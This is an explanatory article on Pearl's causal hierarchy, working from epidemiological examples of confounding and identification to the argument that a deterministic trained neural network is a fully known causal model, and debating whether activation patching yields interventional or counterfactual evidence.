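# Pearl's causal hierarchy applied to deterministic, fully observable neural networks

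## What do Pearl's three levels ask, and why are they hard to reach in epidemiology?

Pearl's causal hierarchy sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels: association (what goes with what), intervention (what happens if someone changes something) and counterfactual (what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different). Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed it from the 1990s onward as part of a mathematical theory of causation. Researchers mainly use it to work out which questions a given body of evidence can answer.

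Pearl's hierarchy belongs to causal inference, which *Causal Inference: A Tale of Three Frameworks* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) defines as the science of understanding the consequences of interventions. Much of the field developed through the study of people. An epidemiologist often cannot intervene, and never sees the same person both with and without a treatment. Researchers who study trained neural networks, however, can read every number a network computes, overwrite any of them, and run the same input again as often as they like. Many of the tools of causal inference exist to get around obstacles that these researchers do not face. Which tools they can drop depends on what each one is for, and this is easiest to see in epidemiology, where the tools are needed.

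### One model, three kinds of question

All three levels come out of a single mathematical object, the structural causal model. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it as a package of four things:

- U, a set of exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model;
- V, a set of endogenous variables, whose values depend on other variables in the model;
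- F, a set of functions, one for each endogenous variable, which computes that variable from its direct causes;
- P(U), a probability distribution over the exogenous variables.

Each setting of U represents one unit, such as a patient. If no variable causes itself, even indirectly, the setting of U determines the value of every other variable. The functions are deterministic, so all the randomness in the model comes from P(U), which represents uncertainty about which unit is being observed.

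The same chapter describes an invented drug that looks quite different at each of the three levels. A quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. Of the resistant patients, 95% have high blood pressure, and none of the others do. Doctors cannot see resistance, so they use blood pressure as a guide and give the drug to 90% of patients with high blood pressure and 10% of those without it. All resistant patients who take the drug survive, and all non-resistant patients who take it die. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of non-resistant patients survive.

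Level 1 is association. A typical question is how likely a patient is to survive, given that the records show the patient took the drug. In symbols this is P(Y=1 | X=1), where X=1 means taking the drug and Y=1 means surviving. This probability is 74%, against 32% for patients who did not take the drug, so the drug looks very effective in the records.

Level 2 is intervention. A typical question is how many patients would survive if a health official gave the drug to everyone. Pearl writes interventions with the do-operator. Evaluating do(X=1) means replacing the function that normally sets X with the constant 1 and leaving every other function and P(U) unchanged. X then no longer depends on blood pressure or anything else, so whatever varies with X must be an effect of X. Here P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is 25%, and P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) is 40%, so giving the drug to everyone would lower survival by 15 percentage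 points compared with giving it to no one. The drug looked better in the records because the doctors were unknowingly selecting resistant patients to receive it.

A level 3 question looks back at cases whose outcome is already known. Some patients went without the drug and died. Would they have lived had they taken it? The expression is P(Y_{X=1}=1 | X=0, Y=0), in which Y_{X=1} means the value Y would have had with X set to 1. It refers to two situations at once, the one that occurred and the one that did not. Pearl's recipe for computing it has three steps, which he calls abduction, action and prediction:

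1. Infer the exogenous variables from what one observed. Patients who went without the drug and died make up 48.3% of the population. Most of them (47.25% of the population) had no resistance; a few (1.05%) had it and were unlucky. So the probability that such a patient was resistant is 0.0105/0.483, or about 2.2%.
2. Change the variable. Replace the function for X with the constant 1.
3. Recompute the outcome, with the exogenous variables distributed as step 1 left them. The drug saves resistant patients and nobody else, so about 2.2% of these patients would have lived.

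Hardly any of them died because they didn't get the drug, so the doctors had withheld it from very few patients it would have saved. We also know from the level 2 result that giving the drug to everyone would be disastrous. Step 1 is the difficult one in practice because the exogenous variables are usually unrecorded.

### Getting from records to an effect

For a real drug, epidemiologists have records rather than the functions of such a model. Suppose a hospital had 200 patients, half of them mild cases and half severe, and its doctors gave a different drug mainly to the severe cases.

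| Patients | Treated | Recovered | Untreated | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20 | 19 (95%) | 80 | 72 (90%) |
| Severe | 80 | 40 (50%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| All | 100 | 59 (59%) | 100 | 80 (80%) |

Overall, 59% of treated patients recovered, compared with 80% of untreated patients, which makes the drug look harmful. But within each row, the treated patients did better. Severity is a confounder because it raises the chance of treatment and lowers the chance of recovery. This pushes treatment and recovery in opposite directions, whatever the drug does.

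The remedy is to compare like with like and then average. With Z for severity, the adjustment formula is

P(Y | do(X=x)) = Σ_z P(Y | X=x, Z=z) · P(Z=z)

For treatment this gives 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 50% = 72.5%, and for no treatment 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65%, so the drug adds 7.5 percentage points. The raw figure for treatment is also an average of the two rows, 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 50% = 59%. The two calculations use the same recovery rates but different weights. The raw comparison weights each row by its share among the patients who received the treatment, P(Z=z | X=x), while adjustment uses its share among all patients, P(Z=z). Epidemiologists call this adjustment standardization.

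The left side of the formula is a level 2 quantity, but the right side contains only level 1 quantities. The two sides are equal only under certain assumptions, which Hernán and Robins (2024) discuss at length in the textbook *Causal Inference*.

The most demanding assumption is that there is no unmeasured confounding. Within each severity group, mild or severe, the treated and untreated patients must be groups that would have fared equally well on average under the same treatment. Hernán and Robins imagine a study of heart transplants in which doctors, unknown to the investigators, prefer to operate on non-smokers. Two patients with the same recorded severity may then differ in whether they smoke, which affects both their treatment and their survival. Recording smoking would let the investigators adjust for it, but other unmeasured factors could remain. The treatment must also not affect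 the variables in Z. Severity measured before the first dose meets this condition, but severity measured a week later may not.

Positivity requires that every treatment being compared occurs in every relevant subgroup. If the doctors had treated all 100 severe cases, the 40% in the table would not exist, and the formula could not be calculated. The requirement covers only the variables that need adjustment, so eye colour matters only if it is a confounder.

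The treatment also has to be well defined. If a patient would survive a heart transplant by a skilled surgeon but not by a clumsy one, the effect of a transplant on that patient has no single value until someone specifies the surgeon. Different versions of a treatment cause no problem if they all lead to the same outcome.

Finally, one unit's treatment must not change another unit's outcome. This assumption, called no interference, routinely fails for contagious diseases, where my neighbour's vaccination protects me, and for teaching programmes, where pupils learn from one another. Under interference, "the effect of the drug on this patient" is incomplete in the same way as "the effect of a transplant" was, because it depends on which treatments other people received.

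A randomized trial meets the first two assumptions by design. A coin toss is unrelated to smoking or anything else about the patient, and it assigns some patients of every kind to each arm. Randomization alone does not standardize the surgeons or stop an infection from spreading between the arms, so those two assumptions still depend on how the investigators run the trial.

### Only one outcome per patient

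We cannot test for unmeasured confounding using the hospital records. We would need to know whether the untreated severe cases would have recovered at the same 50% rate as the treated ones if they had received the drug. They did not receive it, so the records do not include that outcome.

For a unit u, there are two potential outcomes: Y_t(u), the response if u receives the treatment, and Y_c(u), the response if u receives the control. The effect of the treatment on u is the difference Y_t(u) − Y_c(u). We can observe only one of the two outcomes, so we can never observe the difference. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. For example, a child takes either the new arithmetic course or the old one in fourth grade, so we see the child's year-end test result under only one of them.

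Holland added that this does not make causal knowledge impossible, and he described two ways around the problem. One, which he called the scientific solution, relies on assuming that a thing stays the same over time or that two things are alike. Someone who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on is fairly sure of both potential outcomes, assuming that the room would otherwise have stayed dark and that earlier flicks had no lasting effect. Alternatively, an experimenter prepares two samples so carefully that one can stand in for the other. These assumptions are often very reasonable in a laboratory, but they can be doubted, as they would be if the lamp had been flickering all evening.

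In medicine, a crossover experiment gives the same patient first one treatment and then the other. According to Hernán and Robins, this reveals an individual effect only if the first treatment has no lingering influence and neither the patient's untreated state nor the effect itself changes between the two periods. These conditions might hold for a drug that lowers blood pressure for an hour, but the design can't be used for a heart transplant or for any outcome that a patient can have only once.

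The other solution is statistical. It gives up on the individual effect and estimates the average of Y_t(u) − Y_c(u) over a population. This average equals the mean of Y_t minus the mean of Y_c, and the two means can be estimated from different people. Trials do this, but the average can hide large individual effects. Hernán and Robins give a made-up table of both potential outcomes for 20 members of Zeus's family. A transplant would kill six who would otherwise live, save six who would otherwise die, and make no difference to the other eight, so the average effect is zero. Even a perfect trial of unlimited size would find no average effect, although the transplant determines whether 12 of the 20 people live or die.

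### Identification and estimation

The difficulties so far are problems of identification, and they would remain even with data from unlimited patients. A causal quantity is identified if the available kind of evidence, together with the stated assumptions, is compatible with only one value of it. Estimation is the separate task of approximating an identified quantity from a finite sample, and its difficulties depend on the number of patients.

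The hospital table illustrates both. Suppose we drop the assumption of no unmeasured confounding but keep the others. Of the 200 patients, 59 took the drug and recovered. We don't know how the 100 untreated patients would have fared on it, so the recovery rate with everyone treated could be anything from 29.5%, if none of them would have recovered, to 79.5%, if all would have. By the same reasoning, the rate with no one treated is between 40% and 90%. The drug's effect is therefore between −60.5 and +39.5 percentage points. Two million patients in the same proportions would give the same range. With the assumption restored, the effect is 7.5 percentage points.

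That number is still only an estimate if the 200 patients are a sample from a larger population. The 40% recovery rate among untreated severe cases is based on eight recoveries in 20 people. A conventional 95% interval for the adjusted effect, taking the even split between mild and severe as known, runs from about −6 to +21 points. The assumptions identify the effect, but the sample is too small to distinguish it from zero. More patients would help only with this problem.

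Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, describes the division of labour as a procedure. One starts with a causal question and a set of assumptions, derives from them an estimand, a formula that would answer the question if the data were unlimited, and only then uses the actual data to estimate the answer. If no such formula exists, the procedure should stop and report failure. In his example, as in the hospital one, a third variable affects both treatment and outcome. The estimand is the adjustment formula. He points out that the assumptions in this case have no testable consequences. The data can neither support nor refute them, so the answer is only as good as the assumptions.

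### The causal hierarchy theorem

The causal hierarchy theorem, which Bareinboim and colleagues published in book form in 2022, shows that in nearly all cases no method can do without the assumptions. It is easy to read too much into this result.

Suppose the true model, M*, belongs to the class of structural causal models that have no causal loops and share a given finite set of endogenous variables, each with finitely many possible values. A higher level collapses to a lower one, relative to M*, if every model in this class that agrees with M* on all lower-level quantities also agrees with it on all higher-level ones. An investigator who knew all the lower-level facts could then build any model in the class that fitted them and read off the right higher-level answers, even if the model was otherwise wrong. The theorem is that the set of models in which any collapse occurs has measure zero,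 so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being one of them. The measure is ordinary length or volume on a numerical encoding of the models, in which two models count as the same if they agree on everything at level 3.

An example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows the gap between levels 1 and 2. In one world, one coin toss decides whether a patient takes a treatment and a separate toss decides whether the patient recovers, so the treatment does nothing. In a second world, the treatment would cure a quarter of the population, but those people never choose to take it. Both worlds produce identical records, with each combination of treatment and recovery appearing in 25% of patients. Yet if everyone had to take the treatment, 50% would recover in the first world and 75% in the second. No analysis of the records can show which world produced them, however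 many patients they cover.

For these two levels, the proof shows that level 2 never collapses to level 1, which is more than the theorem requires. There are exceptions between levels 2 and 3, such as a model in which the outcome copies the treatment, but they are rare in the sense just given. Even a complete set of experiments therefore generally leaves counterfactual questions open. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) uses different mathematics to reach a related result, that statistical evidence could never verify any assumption strong enough to yield counterfactual probabilities from experimental ones in general.

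Causal inference is still possible, as Bareinboim and colleagues say. The adjustment formula uses level 1 data to answer level 2 questions, but it relies on assumptions about the model. The theorem shows that some such assumptions are unavoidable.

More importantly, the theorem applies only to an investigator who has data generated by a model but not the model itself. Someone who has the functions and the distribution P(U) can compute every quantity at every level directly, as in the invented drug example above, where the 2.2% came from arithmetic and not from a study. In most of science, no one is in that position. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) starts from the premise that the true model is almost never available in practice. Bareinboim and colleagues mention Newtonian mechanics and parts of molecular biology as possible exceptions, where scientists may know the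 mechanisms well enough to simulate them. A trained neural network is another possible exception.

### Networks, activations and patching

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as a piece of text, into an output, such as a probability for each possible next word. It does this through many simple arithmetic steps arranged in layers. Each layer combines numbers from earlier layers using stored numbers called weights, then passes the results on. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed in ordinary use.

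An activation is a number, or a vector of numbers, that the network computes internally while processing an input. Activations vary from input to input, while the network's weights stay the same.

A forward pass, or run, is one computation of the network from input to output. Anyone who has the network on their own computer can save every activation the run produces.

An attention head is a component of the transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of activations for each one. Attention heads move information between tokens. In a typical language model, a head assigns each token a set of weights that sum to one, covering that token and every earlier one. It then uses these weights to average information from those positions and adds the result to the token's vector. Each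 layer has several heads running in parallel, and a researcher can single out the output of any one of them, which is itself an activation.

Activation patching means running a network on one input while replacing chosen activations, usually with values recorded on another input. For example, a researcher might run a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and save the output of one attention head, then run the model on "The Colosseum is in the city of", replace the same head's output with the saved values, and let the rest of the computation proceed. If the probability of "Paris" is higher than in an unpatched run on the Colosseum sentence, the patch caused the increase. Replacing activations with an uninformative value, such as zero or an average over many inputs, is called ablation.

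## In what sense is a trained network a fully known causal model?

Bareinboim and colleagues had to make up the functions in their drug example because nobody knows the real ones for doctors and patients. Anyone with a trained network on their own computer has its functions in a file. The parts of a structural causal model match the parts of a network as follows.

| Part of the model | In the drug example | In a trained network |
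|---|---|---|
| Exogenous variables, U | Resistance and other unrecorded facts about the patient | The input |
| Endogenous variables, V | Blood pressure, treatment, survival | The activations and the output |
| Functions, F | How doctors prescribe and how patients respond | Arithmetic using the weights and activation functions |
| Graph | Which variables directly affect which | The architecture: which numbers feed into which |
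| Distribution, P(U) | How common each kind of patient is | How often each input occurs |

Most of the functions are simple. A neuron, which holds a single activation, multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies an activation function to the total. A common activation function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) writes this step for a whole layer as a⁽ˡ⁾ = σ(W a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + b), where W contains the weights, b contains the constants, and σ is the activation function. W and b are fixed, so they are part of the functions and not variables.

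Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives a formal version for a small network with two layers between its input and its output:

H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂)

X is the exogenous variable, H₁, H₂ and Y are the endogenous variables, and f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the functions. Nothing inside the network is random, so once a researcher fixes an input x and an intervention i, every activation and the output have exactly one value, apart from small rounding differences that hardware can introduce. Asiaee writes State(M, x, i) for these values, where M is the model, and points out that they are a list of numbers, not a distribution. They become random only if the researcher draws x or i at random. The same holds for a patient in the drug example, except that a patient's U is mostly unrecorded, whereas a network's U is the prompt.

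The researcher has to choose P(U), the distribution of inputs, because the network's file does not contain it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) defines the causal model as a network paired with a distribution of inputs that represents the behaviour under study, such as arithmetic or factual questions on one topic. Two researchers who study the same network on different prompts therefore share the functions but have different causal models.

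Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, stated as a formal proposition that a feed-forward network, in which numbers only move from earlier layers to later ones, is a structural causal model. Recurrent networks reuse their own earlier results, which would create causal loops, so the researchers gave each time step its own copy of the variables. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, applied the idea to a 7-billion-parameter language model, under the heading "the compute graph is the causal graph". They wrote interventions with Pearl's do-operator. For example, do(A=ã) replaces the output A of one attention layer at one token with a value ã from another prompt. They noted that, unlike in most causal analysis, the researcher has the causal model "with complete certainty".

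### A toy network at all three levels

Suppose a network takes an input X, which is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. It has two neurons, A = ReLU(X) and B = ReLU(X), and its output is Y = 2A. X is always positive, so A and B both equal X on every ordinary run.

| X | A | B | Y | Y after do(B=3) | Y after do(A=3) | Y after do(A=1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
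| 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

At level 1, a researcher only observes ordinary runs. Y averages 4 across all runs but 6 among runs with B = 3, so seeing B = 3 raises the expected output by 2. B predicts Y perfectly but has no effect on it. X is a confounder, as severity was in the hospital example.

Researchers can easily make this mistake with real networks. They often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from the activations. A probe trained on B would recover X without error, even though the network does not use B. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) warn in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of causal methods for studying networks, that probing can produce many false positives of this kind.

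Level 2 separates the two neurons. Under do(B=3), the average of Y stays at 4. Under do(A=3), Y is 6 on every input.

An example of a level 3 question is what Y would have been if A had been 1, in the run where X was 3 and Y was 6. Pearl's three steps still apply, but abduction, which is difficult with patients, now only requires looking up the input. The researcher then replaces the function for A with the constant 1 and recomputes the output, which is 2. If B had been 1 instead, Y would still have been 6.

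In this network, do(A=1) gives 2 on every input, but in most networks the result depends on which run we ask about. Suppose we add a connection that carries the input past the neurons to the output, and change the output to Y = A + X. Without an intervention, every number in the network is the same as before. But do(A=1) now gives 2, 3 or 4 depending on the input, with an average of 3. In the run with X = 3, it gives 4.

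The two networks are identical at level 1 but differ at levels 2 and 3. As with the two worlds of coin-tossing patients, no analysis of the records could tell them apart, but reading the weights or running a single patch with X = 3 would. Researchers disagree about whether this carries over to patching experiments on real language models. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, consider most counterfactual claims about these models unverifiable with the evidence researchers usually have.

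The first three rows of the table depend only on the functions, while the averages also depend on P(U). If X were 3 half the time, and 1 and 2 a quarter of the time each, the average of Y on ordinary runs would be 4.5 instead of 4, but the answer for any particular run would not change.

The toy network also shows that the architecture limits which arrows the graph can have, and the weights determine which of them exist. In a standard layered network, every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next, so B would connect to Y with a weight of zero. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) derives the graph from the functions rather than from the connections. Under its definition, B has an arrow to Y only if some change in B, with everything else held fixed, changes the output of Y's function. With a weight of zero, no change in B does this, so the graph has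 no arrow from B to Y.

### Choosing the nodes

A network has more than one correct graph, because the researcher decides what counts as a variable. In the toy network, we could treat A and B as a single variable, H = (A, B), which gives the graph X → H → Y. Setting H to (3, 3) correctly gives an output of 6 on every input. But someone who only patches H as a whole will never discover that the output depends only on A.

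We could also leave out both neurons and keep only X → Y, with Y = 2X. This model is correct for all three inputs, but it leaves nothing inside the network to patch. Chattopadhyay and colleagues reduce networks in this way to measure the effect of inputs on outputs, and *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) does the same.

Geiger and colleagues give general rules for dropping and merging variables. To drop a variable, one connects its causes directly to its effects. To merge several variables, one gives the new variable all of their causes and effects. Any intervention still possible in the coarser model then has the same effect as in the finer one. However, merging can create causal loops. For example, a variable that combines a neuron in layer 1 with one in layer 3 could be both a cause and an effect of layer 2. Merging only within a layer avoids this.

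In a language model there are many more options. McGrath and colleagues used whole layer outputs. Their model has 32 layers, each with an attention part and a part that processes each token separately, so there are 64 outputs per token. They said that this was probably too coarse to capture everything of interest, but nobody had yet established the right unit.

Mueller and colleagues compare alternatives such as layers, attention heads and neurons. Whole layers are few enough to test all of them, even with a slow method, but each one carries many kinds of information at once. Attention heads are also easy to test one by one, and they suit questions about how a model combines information from different words. However, their outputs are still vectors, and a single head may do several jobs. Neurons are the smallest units in the network itself. Testing them individually takes at least one run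 per neuron, and testing every combination of n neurons means testing 2ⁿ sets. A neuron may also respond to things with no obvious connection, such as capitalized words, animal names and one-digit numbers.

Another option is to use directions, which are weighted sums of many neurons. The weights in these sums are not part of the network, so the researcher has to find them among infinitely many possibilities. A model written in terms of directions can still be exact. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, two neurons each contain a mixture of two inputs, as if the axes had been rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating them back gives two new variables, each equal to one of the inputs. This loses no information, because repeating the original rotation recovers the neurons' values.

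An intervention also has to specify token positions. In the Eiffel Tower example, "the output of one attention head" could mean its output at the last token or at every token. If the two sentences split into different numbers of tokens, the researcher also has to decide which positions correspond. In the type of language model that McGrath and colleagues studied, activations at one token never depend on later tokens, so the graph has no arrows from later tokens to earlier ones.

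### Known but opaque

Geiger and colleagues describe the low-level details of AI models as "known, but opaque". One of their examples is small enough to work through by hand. A network takes two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂, and computes three activations:

ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁), ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

The output is half the sum of the three activations. For the inputs 5 and 3, the activations are 2, 0 and 8, so the output is 5. We have every equation, so we can predict the result of any patch. For instance, if we change the 0 to 4, the output becomes 7. Still, it takes a moment to see that this network returns the larger of its two inputs.

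A person can use only the last of these descriptions. Geiger and colleagues show that it corresponds to a simpler causal model, with one high-level intermediate variable for whether x₁ is at least as large as x₂ and an output that picks x₁ or x₂ accordingly. A researcher can have every activation and still not know which high-level variables a network uses.

With three activations, we can find the simpler description by inspecting the equations, but with 7 billion parameters we can't. McGrath and colleagues observe that the parameters have no obvious meaning. A 2022 blog post from the Stanford AI Lab, *Faithful, Interpretable Model Explanations via Causal Abstraction*, calls the situation "something of a paradox". Anyone can account for everything a network does by stepping through its arithmetic, but this would not answer the questions people have, such as whether the model treats all groups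 fairly or is safe to deploy. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) reserves the word "interpretation" for a causal graph that explains the network's computation and is much smaller than the network's full causal graph.

In most sciences, changing one variable and seeing another respond reveals part of an unknown causal graph. Bleher points out that in a neural network, intervening on single neurons reveals links to all the neurons downstream, which just reproduces the architecture the researcher already knew. Learning something new requires a narrower question, such as how much a particular attention head contributes to the answer "Paris" on a particular set of prompts.

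A causal model of a network is also different from a causal model of whatever the network makes predictions about. McGrath and colleagues say they are not claiming that networks form causal models of their training data. Suppose a network trained on the 200 hospital records to predict recovery from treatment alone matched the recovery rates in the records exactly. It would predict a 59% chance of recovery for treated patients and 80% for untreated ones. Changing its input from "untreated" to "treated" would therefore lower the prediction by 21 percentage points. This is the exact causal effect of the input on the prediction, and running the network twice would confirm it. Under the assumptions behind the adjustment formula, however, the drug itself raised the recovery rate by 7.5 percentage points.

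## Does patching measure an intervention or a counterfactual?

When an effect varies from one unit to the next, the interventional distributions at level 2 may not determine the counterfactuals at level 3. For example, two models can share a variable A that an experimenter can set to 0 or 1, a fair coin U, and an output Y. In the first model, Y = A XOR U, so Y is 1 when A and U differ and 0 when they match. In the second, Y = U, so A has no effect.

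| U | XOR model, A = 0 | XOR model, A = 1 | Copying model, A = 0 | Copying model, A = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Changing A flips Y for every unit in the XOR model and for none in the copying model, but P(Y=1 | do(A=a)) is 0.5 in both models for both settings of A. If A were a drug, U an unrecorded trait of the patient, and Y survival, a trial would find 50% survival in both arms under either model, and adding patients would not help distinguish the models. Ibeling and Icard use almost the same model as an illustration and observe that experiments on it reveal little of its causal structure.

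In a network, U can be one bit of the input, and the researcher knows its value. There are only two possible inputs, so running each one with A set to 0 and again with A set to 1 takes four runs. If Y changes between the two runs on the same input, the network is the XOR one.

A trial cannot answer the XOR question, because that requires comparing Y's function at A=0 with Y's function at A=1 for one value of U. More generally, *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) states that an experimenter cannot evaluate the same mechanism twice on a single unit with conflicting inputs. In a network, however, a second run can start from the same input as the first. For artificial agents in a simulator, *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) likewise recommends resetting the system to the chosen state, making the change, and running it again. This is not always possible, for example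 when the agent acts in the real world.

The researcher also has to record which runs used the same input. Someone who ran half the inputs with A=0 and the other half with A=1, and kept only the two averages, would know no more than the people running the trial.

Activation patching normally involves running the same prompt with and without a change. It therefore seems to give level 3 (counterfactual) evidence, though some researchers disagree.

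### The argument for level 2

Joshi and colleagues hold that patching and ablation give level 2 evidence, and that a level 3 claim needs something these methods do not supply. Their example is refusal, where a language model declines a harmful request. A level 2 question is whether overwriting some activations changes how often the model refuses. A level 3 question is what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it complied with. An answer to the level 2 question supports the claim that intervening on these activations changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the activations are the refusal mechanism or that the result will hold for new kinds of prompt.

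The main argument applies Pearl's three steps for evaluating a counterfactual to a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The counterfactual is what the model would have output if its layer 5 activations had taken the values they have for "The Colosseum is in".

1. Abduction means working out what explains this particular run. Joshi and colleagues ask what it was about the model's internal state, beyond the recorded activations, that led to "Paris".
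2. Action means replacing the layer 5 activations with the Colosseum values.
3. Prediction means running the rest of the computation while holding fixed whatever abduction inferred.

According to Joshi and colleagues, standard patching carries out only the action step of a counterfactual. The other two steps, abduction and prediction, need a structural causal model that specifies how the hidden variables interact, and the ability to intervene does not provide one. They conclude that most "counterfactual" claims about language models are interventional (level 2) claims.

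They apply this to necessity. A typical patching study selects a set of components S, overwrites their activations h_S with new values h̃_S, and finds that the output distribution shifts on average:

E[p(y | do(h_S := h̃_S), x)] ≠ E[p(y | x)]

The average is over prompts x. Researchers then often describe S as the mechanism behind the behaviour, which implies that the model needed S. For a particular prompt x₀, Joshi and colleagues write that stronger claim as

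y_{h_S←0}(x₀) ≠ y(x₀)

In words, the output on x₀ would have been different if the activations of S had been zero. The paper classifies this as a level 3 claim, which "requires a structural model specifying what is held fixed".

### How often wording outruns method

Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of how papers describe their results. They gave two scores to each of 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals, dated 2021 to 2026. The first score was the highest level the claim's method could support (1 for probes, 2 for patching and ablation, 3 for tests of necessity or uniqueness). The second was the level its wording implied (1 for phrases such as "correlates with", 2 for "causally affects", 3 for "encodes" or "the circuit"). A claim had a gap if its wording scored higher than its method.

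The main annotator was Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, under human oversight. Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 99 had a gap (53.5%, 95% interval 44% to 63%). In 76 of these the gap was one level, typically a patching result described in level 3 language. In the other 23 it was two levels, as when researchers train a probe and report what the model "encodes".

These figures are uncertain. Seven language models, one of them Opus 4.5 again with a fixed prompt, scored the same claims independently. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.66 for the method scores, above the threshold of 0.6 the researchers had set in advance, but only 0.56 for the wording scores and for the gaps. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34.4% to 65.6% across the seven models, and was 41.9% on Opus 4.5's second attempt. The original share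 fell from 53.5% to 47.0% when the researchers excluded 12 gaps that rested only on a definite article or a conventional verb. They say the study measures how a reader might interpret the wording, not whether the findings are wrong.

The scoring rules also separate levels 2 and 3 inconsistently. The codebook puts activation patching at level 2, but puts patching used to determine what would have happened on one particular prompt at level 3. It scores "encodes" as level 3 wording, while a checklist for researchers in the same paper lists "X encodes Y" as an associational claim. It scores "the circuit" as level 3 because the phrase suggests that no other circuit could do the same job, although Joshi and colleagues say elsewhere that failing to rule out alternatives is not a mismatch of levels. A researcher could know exactly what each patch does on every prompt and still not know whether another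 circuit could do the same job, so many of the gaps would remain a problem even if patching reached level 3.

### The argument for level 3

The opposing argument uses the same three steps. In a deterministic network, abduction only means looking up the prompt. The prompt and the weights fix every activation, whether or not anyone recorded it, so nothing else in the model's internal state led to "Paris". In Joshi and colleagues' notation, too, each layer's activations are a function of the previous layer's, starting from the prompt, with no noise term.

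The action step is the patch, and the prediction step is the rest of the forward pass. Both steps need a structural causal model, and the network is one, so evaluating the necessity formula for a single prompt takes one extra run. In the toy network with A = ReLU(X) and Y = A + X, the output for X = 3 was 6. If we set A to 0 and run the network on the same input, the output is 3, so the output of 6 depended on A in that run.

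Joshi and colleagues are right that someone has to specify what stays fixed. Suppose a network has A = X, a later neuron C = A, and output Y = A + C. For X = 3, the output is 6. If we set A to 0 and let C respond, the output is 0. If we set A to 0 but hold C at its original value of 3, the output is 3. These are exact answers to two different questions. In Pearl's definition, do(A=0) replaces only A's function, so C responds. A researcher who wants to know what A contributes apart from C can also intervene on C to hold it at 3. Once the researcher has chosen what to hold fixed, the network determines the output.

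Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, defends a similar position for changes to the prompt. Suppose a model received prompt x and produced output y. What might it have produced if the prompt had been x*? Beckers's "simple semantics" is to run the model on x* and look:

P*(Y* = y* | Y = y, X = x, X* = x*) = P(Y = y* | X = x*)

The asterisks mark the hypothetical case. The original prompt and output do not appear on the right side because they do not affect the answer. Beckers writes that everyone agrees this is correct when the model is deterministic. Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word, to zero makes the model deterministic, at least approximately. The model is then a function from prompts to outputs, and a corollary in the paper confirms that the simple semantics holds.

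Beckers also proves the same equation for models that choose words at random, provided one treats the randomness as a basic feature of the model and not as the product of hidden variables. Beckers calls this a particularly strong case of the collapse of the causal hierarchy, since all three levels give the same probabilities when one conditions only on the prompt. This treatment of randomness is more controversial, but the deterministic case does not depend on it. Beckers also warns that the questions remain different even when the probabilities are equal, because an observation is about what happened and a counterfactual is about what might have happened.

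These results cover changes to the prompt. Beckers explicitly leaves out interventions on the inner workings of the model, so they do not settle the dispute about patching. But the deterministic argument extends easily. Let g_a(x) be the output when the network runs on prompt x with A set to a. This is a function of the prompt, as the unpatched network is. Let E be anything we observed in the original run on x. Then

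P(Y=y | do(A=a), X=x) = P(Y_{A=a}=y | X=x, E)

and both sides are 1 if g_a(x) = y and 0 otherwise. The left side is a level 2 quantity for the narrowest possible subgroup, a single prompt. The right side is a level 3 quantity. E makes no difference because x already determines everything in the original run. One patched run therefore answers both questions.

For activations in a deterministic network, patching and counterfactual conditioning always coincide when the whole prompt is known. Joshi and colleagues list the question of when the two coincide in transformers as open. They mention the residual stream, the vector that a transformer keeps for each token and that every component adds to, as a possible exception. Changing what one head adds to it changes the input of many later components, which makes the effect harder to interpret. But those components respond as C does above, and their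 responses are part of the counterfactual.

They also ask whether anyone can construct tasks on which the level 2 and level 3 answers provably differ. The XOR and copying networks are an example if the level 2 answer is an average over inputs. One of their examples of a question that safety testing needs to answer is whether an output would have been harmful without an intervention. Answering it only requires running the same prompt without the intervention.

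Interventions and counterfactuals can differ when text is sampled randomly. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) argue that they are distinct in language models, and point out that two models can agree on every intervention but differ on counterfactuals. In their own model, however, all the noise comes from sampling words. The vectors and next-word probabilities that the network computes from a given text are deterministic.

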